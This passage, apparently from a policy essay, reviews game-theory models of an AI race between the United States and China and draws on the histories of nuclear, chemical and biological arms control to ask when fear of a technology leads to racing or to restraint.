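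*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, expresses the threshold as the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once that probability passes 10%. If losing control is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold. The post answers critics who say that an agreement would make sense only if doom were more likely than not.

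This is right about the type of game, but it makes agreement look easier than it is. At the threshold, a state needs to be certain that its rival will show restraint. If the probability of losing control is 20% instead of 10%, and losing the race is as bad as winning is good, the required confidence falls to about 44%. That figure rises if losing is worse, as in case (c). The post's author adds in a comment that if the loser's AI could also escape control, restraint might become the best choice whatever the rival does.

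Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. A state that pauses takes no risk of catastrophe, and one that races and wins takes a 15% risk, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They find four "worlds":

- Safe Harmony, in which both states pause whatever the other does
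- Trust, which is a stag hunt
- Preemption, in which both race
- Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it

The model's formulas give two thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A mutual pause becomes stable when an uncontrolled superintelligence is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing becomes a state's best choice whatever its rival does only when the ratio reaches about 8.9. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is less inclined to sprint when it doubts that anyone can win. Confident announcements that superintelligence is within reach may therefore encourage racing, even when they are meant as warnings.

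Roussel and colleagues think the world may be moving toward a stable moratorium, because experts, the public and governments have become more worried since 2023. The weak part of their argument is that they hold the other variables constant. Over the same period, governments could also have come to believe that the winner's advantage is larger or that superintelligence is closer, and both beliefs favour racing. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

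### The same premise, different conclusions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From this they derive three dangers for a state that races. First, its rivals would have reason to attack before it finished. Second, a system able to defeat every army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and such a sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop controls. Third, whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

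Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. According to their text, a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone, though the printed table appears to swap these two values. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a state sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will also restrain. They argue more generally that the required confidence falls as the benefit of mutual restraint grows, so verification could build trust even if it were far from perfect. However, the 11% threshold is low only because mutual restraint is worth 10, a number they chose to illustrate the structure of the game.

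Game models also provide a counterargument to Sears, who thought that a state acts against its own interest in survival when it fails to remove a threat to humanity. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence would destroy everyone, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as destruction and care only about national survival, they will build it.

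Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that governments alarmed enough to take the safety risks seriously will also realize that lasting economic and military dominance is at stake. He thinks any arms control agreement would be very unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. In terms of the worked example, he claims that whatever raises c1 also raises V and L.

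The two sides can agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a more powerful AI adds more to the danger or to the prize. A model cannot be used to answer that question.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) shows that the outcome depends heavily on which fears go into a model. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both sides adopt a policy of sabotage. This is one of the few models in which a state can set its rival back, a strategy related to denial but more aggressive. Adding "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, although repetition can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Adding the accumulating risks of misuse, loss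 of control and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

Martin and Kelly (2026) make the most recent argument for restraint in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security in November. They argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that can be confident the other will also show restraint. The second part of their argument, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, addresses this by proposing limits on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit.

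### When the rivals are unequal

The worked example gives both states 0 for mutual restraint, which is too simple if one of them is ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose that in case (b) mutual restraint is worth −2 to China because it preserves the American lead. China would then do better by racing alone, which is worth −1. The United States can foresee this, so it races too, even though its own payoffs have not changed and both governments fear the technology.

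One response is to make racing less attractive. Salib wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. If that means threatening to hold back China's AI, the United States would be using the threat of denial to obtain self-restraint from both sides. Another response is to reward restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that a laggard will sometimes agree not to pursue a dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it. But a leader that sees the laggard as the main threat would be reluctant to share anything.

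### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models assume that both governments see the same payoffs. Suppose instead that American leaders see case (b) and Chinese leaders see case (a). China then races regardless of what it expects the United States to do. If American leaders understand this, they race too, and end up with a payoff of −6 by their own estimate. A warning that convinces only one government may therefore worry that government without changing its policy. The result is the same if Chinese leaders are just as worried but American leaders don't believe it. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both suggest that later models include differing beliefs.

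The models also treat each country as a single developer, or assume that its government directs the companies, but several American companies compete with one another as well as with China. A company that gets ahead keeps much of the gain, while the rest of the world bears most of the expected loss from a catastrophe, so the company's payoffs may resemble case (a) even if the country's resemble case (b). A government has to impose restraint on these companies before it can offer restraint to a rival country. Armstrong and colleagues usually find more danger with more teams, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a moratorium.

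Domestic politics is missing too. Roussel and colleagues call it a set of "nested games" and give the example of a governing party that must win the next presidential election. A leader who restrains AI development may lose office if a rival pulls ahead, whereas a catastrophe might come years later under another leader. For the leader, V and L are then large and c1 is small, even if the reverse is true for the country. Officials whose budgets grow with the threat from a rival have a similar bias.

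## How fear of nuclear weapons led to a race and then to limits

Game models take each government's fears as given, but in the history of nuclear weapons those fears changed several times. The first warning to reach an American president was that a rival might build the bomb. Later warnings were about the bomb itself, whoever had it. Comparing what followed each kind of warning gives only a rough test of whether the framing matters, because crises, costs and technology changed too.

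### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard. Its two main warnings were that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Einstein asked for faster research and a secure supply of ore but did not propose any limits.

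Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, read him the letter that October and stressed the danger of Germany doing such research, according to the Library of Congress (2020). In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), the president announced a board to investigate. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, says he approved uranium research because he believed Hitler must not be the only one with the bomb. This was national securitization with a very small audience, and it led to racing.

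Einstein's letter was only one cause of the Manhattan Project. The first grant was just $6,000, and the work grew after British scientists supplied evidence that a bomb was feasible. The United States might well have built one without the letter.

The fear behind the letter also proved wrong. According to the Nuclear Museum, the German programme "never came remotely close" to a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that he would not have lifted a finger had he known this. By 1945 Szilard was more afraid of what the United States would do with the bomb, and he organized a petition among the project's scientists. But the work continued after Germany surrendered that May. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was unusual in having left the project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious programme.

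### The campaign for international control

After Hiroshima, many of the same scientists campaigned on fear of the bomb itself. They founded the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and toured the country describing what one bomb would do to an American city. They argued that there was no defence, that the American monopoly would not last, and that only international control could prevent a ruinous arms race.

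They persuaded some influential officials. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published a plan drafted by a panel under David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical thinker. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspectors watching national programmes would always be guessing at intentions, because a reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium. The panel proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer activities to individual countries. Any government caught operating a uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The plants would be spread among countries so that a state that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive lead and the others would have time to respond.

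Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", the line that opens Lewis-Jones's *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. Baruch added to the plan swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

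The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then discuss controls, and the veto would remain. Each government proposed a plan under which the other would take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and stopped Soviet research while the United States still had a monopoly. The United States would have had to give up its bombs under Gromyko's plan without being able to check what the Soviet Union was building. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

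The Baruch Plan might have failed even if it had been better drafted. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme about two weeks after Hiroshima, before anyone had offered him a plan, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Uchaev and Kvartalnov use these negotiations as the first of their two cases of leaders reinterpreting a danger to humanity as one that states can tolerate.

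The campaign shows that the choice of referent object, the thing to be protected, does little to determine policy. Baruch spoke for humanity, but his plan preserved his country's monopoly for as long as possible. Bertrand Russell, who feared for civilization, argued in the late 1940s that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, by threat of war if necessary. Most Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb. The historian Paul Boyer later argued that the scientists' frightening descriptions had prepared the public to support American nuclear superiority. If a bomb could destroy Chicago, having more bombs than the Soviet Union could seem the safest course.

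### The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials began to debate building a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Most of them wrote that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide and wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Two others, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other countries to make the same pledge. They pointed out that monitors could detect a hydrogen bomb test from a distance and the United States could respond to a violation with its existing arsenal.

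Fermi and Rabi were in effect arguing that L, in the worked example from the game theory section, was small. The United States would lose little if the Soviet Union cheated, so it could risk offering restraint. Truman did not accept this. By participants' accounts, he asked his advisers in January 1950 whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and approved the programme in a meeting that lasted a few minutes.

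Soviet work was already under way. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading physicists, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Truman may therefore have been right about Stalin, but he decided without testing the Fermi–Rabi proposal.

Some thinkers drew the opposite lesson from the new bomb, that states could be secure only by moving beyond national security. Van Munster and Sylvest (2014), in *Reclaiming nuclear politics?*, call them "nuclear realists". They included Bertrand Russell and John Herz, who described the security dilemma. They had a public audience, but no government adopted their programme.

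In the late 1950s, Americans again feared a larger Soviet arsenal than existed. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American analysts predicted that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still above the true number of about four.

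Correcting the false belief about Soviet strength did not undo the plans, contracts and political promises based on it, and the American build-up continued. The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, and Kennedy went on to order 1,000 new long-range missiles. The real gap favoured the United States, which was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

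### How the limits came about

The table lists the main agreements and what each one left free.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | No weapons; it set up a direct link between leaders | All weapons | In place |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests and production | In force |
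| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of weapons to new states | Existing arsenals, apart from a promise to negotiate | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Offensive missiles | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads per missile, and bombers | Expired in 1977 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Long-range, air-launched and sea-launched missiles | Ended in 2019 |
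| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Short-range weapons and stored warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Short-range weapons and stored warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

Nuclear tests gave people a reason to fear the weapons in peacetime. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and researchers later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. A government's own tests endangered its citizens, as did its rival's, so parents had reason to press their own government for a ban. Talks began in 1958 but stalled over how to check for underground tests. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three.

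The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also made the leaders themselves fear losing control of events. Some messages between Moscow and Washington had taken around twelve hours, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline the following June. They then made a test ban possible by leaving out underground tests, which they could not verify. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere without entering the other's territory, so they banned those. American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing would be vigorous, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before it. The treaty reduced fallout, the part of the danger that most frightened ordinary people. Public protest declined, and the arms race continued with less opposition.

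**Non-proliferation.** In 1963 Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. China first tested a bomb in 1964, and Soviet leaders particularly feared that West Germany would get one. Washington and Moscow therefore both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, and they could do so without giving up any of their own warheads. For them, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was mostly a way to deny the bomb to others. The countries that renounced the bomb were restraining themselves, and they wanted something in return: a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament, help with civilian reactors, and in some cases protection by a nuclear ally. International inspectors would check that civilian nuclear material was not diverted to weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

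**Missile defences and SALT.** American officials came to worry that a missile defence system would lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles to overwhelm it. This fear of how the two arsenals would interact was close to what Herz had described, and it took years to spread. When the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, could not see what was wrong with defending one's own people. Scientists from both countries had been discussing the problem in private meetings, and Soviet officials eventually accepted the argument.

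Persuasion alone was not enough to produce limits. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers because a freeze would have preserved the American lead. By about 1970 it had caught up. Satellites could count missile silos, and the two sides agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, and in 1969 the US Senate approved one system only because the vice president broke a tie. The treaty on defences, the first arms deal between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, thus banned something neither side was sure it wanted. SALT I limited launchers but not the warheads on them, and both sides began fitting several warheads to each missile.

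**The INF Treaty and nuclear winter.** In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed new missiles aimed at Western Europe, and in 1983 NATO began deploying its own. Soviet commanders feared American missiles that could reach their territory in minutes. Huge crowds protested in Western Europe, fearing that a nuclear war would be fought on their soil. In New York, about a million people marched in 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan had come to office promising a build-up, but he too was horrified by the prospect of nuclear war. In 1985 he and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

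Warnings of nuclear winter were the most direct attempt to make nuclear weapons frightening to whoever used them. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause crops to fail far from any target. A first strike might then ruin the attacker even if nobody struck back. If leaders had believed this, they would have expected to lose much more from racing alone. Gorbachev later said that the research had strongly influenced him, but the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the findings strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile shield. Other scientists soon calculated a milder effect, and arsenals stayed far above the level at which Sagan's group expected a nuclear winter. Sears's verdict of at least partial success is generous if success is measured by how many weapons remained.

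Gorbachev's leadership was the decisive change. He wanted to relieve an economy burdened by military spending, accepted intrusive inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, and in 1987 stopped insisting that limits on the American missile shield come first. The treaty followed that December. Reagan's admirers credit NATO's deployment with giving the Soviet Union a reason to bargain, while peace activists credit the public pressure that made the missiles politically damaging for Western governments, and both can be right. The proposal that neither side have such missiles began as a slogan of the European left, and Reagan adopted it in 1981, when few people expected Moscow to agree.

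The largest reductions came as the superpowers' fear of each other faded. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, and each then announced, without a treaty, that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. By then Western officials were less worried about a Soviet attack than about who would control the Soviet weapons if the country broke up.

### Has fear kept the weapons from being used?

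No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this to a "nuclear taboo", a shared sense that using these weapons is wrong in a way that other killing in war is not. If she is right, fear of the bomb discouraged governments from using it even while they kept building more.

To separate the effect of the taboo from fear of retaliation, Tannenwald uses cases in which the United States held back despite facing little or no risk of nuclear retaliation from its opponent, including Vietnam and Iraq in 1991. She also cites records of officials complaining about the taboo. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wanted to remove it so that the United States could treat nuclear weapons like any others. Deterrence also doesn't easily explain why Argentina was willing to invade the Falkland Islands, which belonged to Britain,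 a nuclear power.

But a taboo is only one possible reason for holding back when retaliation is unlikely. The United States may also have held back in Vietnam because North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese allies, the jungle offered few good targets, and using the bomb would have set a precedent that might later hurt the United States. Survey evidence also suggests that public revulsion is shallow. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that nearly 60% of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it avoided a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Deterrence probably better explains the two superpowers' restraint toward each other, and the taboo helps most in explaining restraint in wars against weaker states, but neither required any country to give up its nuclear weapons.

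### Why states kept them

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, argues that states came to depend on the bomb before they agreed on its danger. He treats this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, which is also when people know least about its dangers.

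The bomb also seemed useful. Rendall argues that people credit it with making major wars rarer, though a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of failure were 1% a year, a number chosen only for illustration, the risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term and about 63% over a century. Each generation enjoys most of the benefit and passes much of the danger on to later ones. Rendall does not think the public calculates so coldly. In surveys, people treat nuclear war as a problem for the distant future and one they can do nothing about.

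Nuclear weapons and AI, which Rendall compares, may differ in how long the danger lasts. Nuclear danger lasts as long as the weapons do, but many people expect the danger from superintelligent AI to end once someone learns to align it, meaning to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Rendall doubts that anyone will solve alignment once and for all, in which case the danger from AI would last too.

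The argument explains why countries keep nuclear weapons better than it explains how many they keep. Countries got rid of most of the world's warheads within a few decades, despite depending on them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the threats around it receded. Restraint also sometimes failed despite consensus about the danger. Truman's scientific advisers agreed before the hydrogen bomb existed that it would be terribly dangerous, but he had it built because the Soviet Union might build one.

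Lewis-Jones explains the dependence through ontological security, a state's confidence in its identity as distinct from its physical safety. Familiar routines support that confidence even when they are dangerous. A long rivalry gives each side a sense of who it is. NATO describes itself as a nuclear alliance and says it will remain one as long as nuclear weapons exist. Lewis-Jones infers that survival cannot be the real motive for deterrence, because deterrence puts survival at risk.

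This does not follow, because disarming also carries risks, and a leader who thinks them greater can choose deterrence for the sake of survival. The theory is also hard to test, because Lewis-Jones treats modest arms control as part of the same routine, so building weapons and limiting them both count as evidence for it. It is easier to accept the practical conclusion that states will protect humanity from nuclear war only if they come to see this as part of their own national security. Lewis-Jones proposes "common security", in which rivals seek safety together instead of against each other.

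### Warheads and limits in 2026

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, more than two decades after the test ban, and had fallen to about 12,187 by the start of 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), who publish these estimates in the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, stress that most of the reduction took place in the 1990s. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, attribute the reduction to a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow. Both accounts can be right, since START I dates from 1991, but the timing suggests that treaties reduced stockpiles most when the rivalry behind the weapons was already ending.

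The total number of warheads is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling ones they had already retired. About 9,745 warheads are in military stockpiles, and that number is rising. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total will soon rise too. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, which some Americans cite as a reason for the United States to deploy more warheads.

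No treaty now limits American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty lapsed. Donald Trump first said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but in January he said that "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. Such weapons were last without a treaty cap in 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The American government wants a new agreement that includes China, which has long objected that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

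On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but that their statement contained no steps toward limits. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Kimball, 2026) calls the outcome "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that a similar dialogue, which also includes Britain and France, has produced no tangible results since 2010. Xi called nuclear weapons a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity and said that states should eventually destroy them all. Trump told an interviewer that a country needs only about ten, but that he would find deep cuts hard to make.

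## How chemical and biological weapons came to be banned

Governments have limited their nuclear weapons, but they have completely banned biological and chemical weapons. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, a 1993 treaty bans chemical weapons, and nearly every state has joined both. Fear of these weapons helped bring about the bans, but many military officers and officials also doubted that the weapons were worth having. It is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

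| Agreement | What it forbids | What it leaves free | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas | Other ways of releasing gas, and production | Nobody |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using chemical or bacteriological weapons in war | Production and stockpiling | Nobody at first; since 1987 the UN secretary-general can investigate alleged use |
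| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Medical and defensive research | No inspectors; a state can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Industrial and medical chemicals, and tear gas for policing | An international inspectorate |

### From The Hague to Geneva

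Delegates at a peace conference in The Hague agreed to the first ban in 1899, renouncing gas shells before any army had them. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, find that the delegates agreed largely because they did not expect the promise to matter.

In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. This arguably did not break the existing ban on gas shells, but soon all the main armies were firing those too. Generals hoped that gas would break the deadlock in the trenches, and it looked cheap. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* cites the developer of a British device who calculated that mass production would bring the cost of killing Germans down to sixteen shillings each. Gas did not break the deadlock, but it killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million more.

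This qualifies Matthew Rendall's argument that a technology is easiest to control when it is new. States readily renounced gas in 1899 because they gave up nothing by doing so, and they broke their promise as soon as gas looked useful.

After the war, military experts did not want a special ban on gas. According to Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the League of Nations' military advisers concluded in 1920 that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers. They also thought limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use. Many of the chemicals had commercial uses, and a dye works could easily switch to making poison gas.

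At a naval conference in Washington in the winter of 1921–22, a subcommittee proposed forbidding only gas attacks on cities and other groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, set this proposal aside and won agreement to a ban on any use of gas in war. He knew the public supported a full ban. SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971) mentions a national survey in which 366,975 people wanted to abolish gas warfare and 19 preferred the subcommittee's limits, though a result this lopsided suggests that few supporters of gas took part.

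France disliked the treaty's rules on submarines and never ratified it, so it did not take effect. But in 1925 a conference in Geneva on the arms trade reused the treaty's wording on gas in a one-page protocol and added a ban on bacteriological weapons. The delegates did not think they had the authority to create a new rule about gas, so they presented theirs as confirming an old one, with the careless promise of 1899 as a precedent.

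The Geneva Protocol had large gaps. It did not restrict production, and it bound its parties only toward one another. Many governments also declared that they would stop observing it toward any enemy that broke it, so it was mostly a promise not to use gas first.

Some supporters of a ban spoke on behalf of humanity. In an early macrosecuritizing move, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, Edvard Beneš, told the League in 1923 that chemical and bacteriological weapons were making war so dangerous "as to threaten the very existence of mankind and civilisation". The scientists the League consulted were calmer, and struggled to see a military use for typhus or plague because nobody could confine an epidemic to the enemy.

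### Did the gas lobby create the taboo?

*The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, by the political scientist Richard Price, is the best-known account of how gas acquired its stigma. Price uses "taboo" to mean that governments treat the use of gas as illegitimate even where it would be effective. He argues that the properties of gas did not make this inevitable, since high explosives did more damage in the First World War and remained ordinary weapons. He attributes the taboo to a series of historical accidents, beginning with the Hague declaration.

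One of these accidents is that people who wanted more gas may have helped to get it banned. Price and Tannenwald make this claim about both the United States and Britain. They write that gas might never have reached the international agenda without "an interwar hysteria" caused by two lobbies. Chemical companies wanted tariffs against German competitors, and the army departments responsible for gas wanted to survive in peacetime. Both exaggerated the danger from new gases to argue that the country had to be prepared. According to Price and Tannenwald, this backfired by prompting new efforts to ban gas.

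According to SIPRI, the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, under General Amos Fries, hired professional publicists and lobbied Congress. It announced that it had discovered lewisite, a liquid so poisonous that three drops on the skin would kill. Other publicists added that a dozen large lewisite bombs might have wiped out the population of Berlin. The German army had already considered lewisite in 1916 and rejected it.

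Besides frightening people, the Service spent much of the 1920s trying to make gas seem humane and useful, as Faith (2010) shows in *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government*. It pointed out that fewer than 2% of the American soldiers treated for gas had died. It developed insecticides, tested a gas device to protect post office safes, and in 1924 treated President Calvin Coolidge's cold in a chamber of dilute chlorine. According to Faith, Fries began his campaign because so many soldiers and civilians already wanted to be rid of gas, which had caused almost a third of American casualties.

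There is good evidence that the lobbies exaggerated, but weaker evidence that they created the stigma. SIPRI says only that it is "reasonable to suppose" that propaganda influenced Hughes's advisers. The lobbies' main contribution was probably the image of aircraft gassing whole cities, which made civilians, and not only soldiers, fear gas. Hughes's advisers used this image when they warned that gas could undo centuries of progress.

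The same lobby then kept the United States out of the Protocol. Fries, the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups campaigned against it, according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, urged ratification and warned of "the possible poisoning of whole populations", as History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* reports. The Senate did not consent until 1974.

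Fries had made a national securitizing move to get money for gas, and much of his audience agreed that gas was dangerous but demanded a ban. This is the reverse of the earlier hypothetical in which a scientist asks a minister to limit AI and the minister orders more of it. The public's view prevailed in Washington partly because powerful officials in the American government also opposed gas. The army's chief of staff and the secretary of war had both wanted to abolish the Service. After the Washington treaty, the War Department restricted its research to protection against gas.

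### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937. Many Europeans expected gas raids on their cities when war broke out in 1939, and the British government issued tens of millions of masks. But Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did not use gas against one another in battle. Moral scruples cannot explain the German government's restraint, since it murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps.

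Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for why most countries refrained from using gas. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt both threatened to answer gas with gas. Germany had developed nerve agents, far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but its leaders were told that the Allies probably had them too. The exceptions fit this explanation. Italy used gas against Ethiopia and Japan used it against China, neither of which could reply in kind, but Japan was careful not to use it against American troops.

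Price and Tannenwald answer that fear of retaliation does not explain why gas was treated differently from other weapons. Britain and Germany burned each other's cities although each knew the other would respond. If fear of retaliation were enough to prevent an attack, it should have prevented those raids too. Something must already have set gas apart, so that both sides would notice if either used it.

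They also list wars in which a country held back from using gas against an enemy who could not retaliate. Their best example is the American campaign in the Pacific, where Japanese soldiers were dug into caves and American tests suggested that gas would be very effective. The French war in Algeria and the American war in Vietnam are weaker examples, because SIPRI's catalogue of uses and alleged uses has an entry for Algeria, and American forces spread huge quantities of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

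Another explanation is that gas was not very useful. It depends on the wind, it burdens the army that carries it, and masks and protective clothing block much of its effect. Price and Tannenwald reply that military experts never agreed about this and often judged gas favourably. Traditional officers often resist new weapons, but armies rarely abandon them altogether.

The taboo probably had its greatest effect years before the Second World War, by limiting military budgets for gas. SIPRI finds that after 1922 no army would openly ask for money for offensive gas warfare. Armies therefore entered the war poorly prepared to use gas, which made it less attractive and made retaliation look more damaging. The threat of retaliation and the limited usefulness of gas may explain why armies didn't use it in 1940, but public hostility had helped to make it less useful.

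Price and Tannenwald also have an explanation for Italy's use of chemical weapons in Ethiopia. The taboo was part of an idea of how "civilized" nations fought one another, and the Italians argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted among them. But the countries Europeans called uncivilized were also the least able to retaliate, so these cases cannot show which explanation is right.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

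On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. The following February he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The government destroyed its stocks over the next three years and continued only defensive research.

American scientists had succeeded in making biological weapons work. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Trials in the Pacific had suggested that aircraft could infect people over very large areas.

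Nixon's advisers had several national security reasons for ending the US biological weapons program. Germs take days to make people ill, and their effects depend on the weather, so a commander could not rely on them in battle. Germs might also infect the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying he would respond to one with a nuclear strike.

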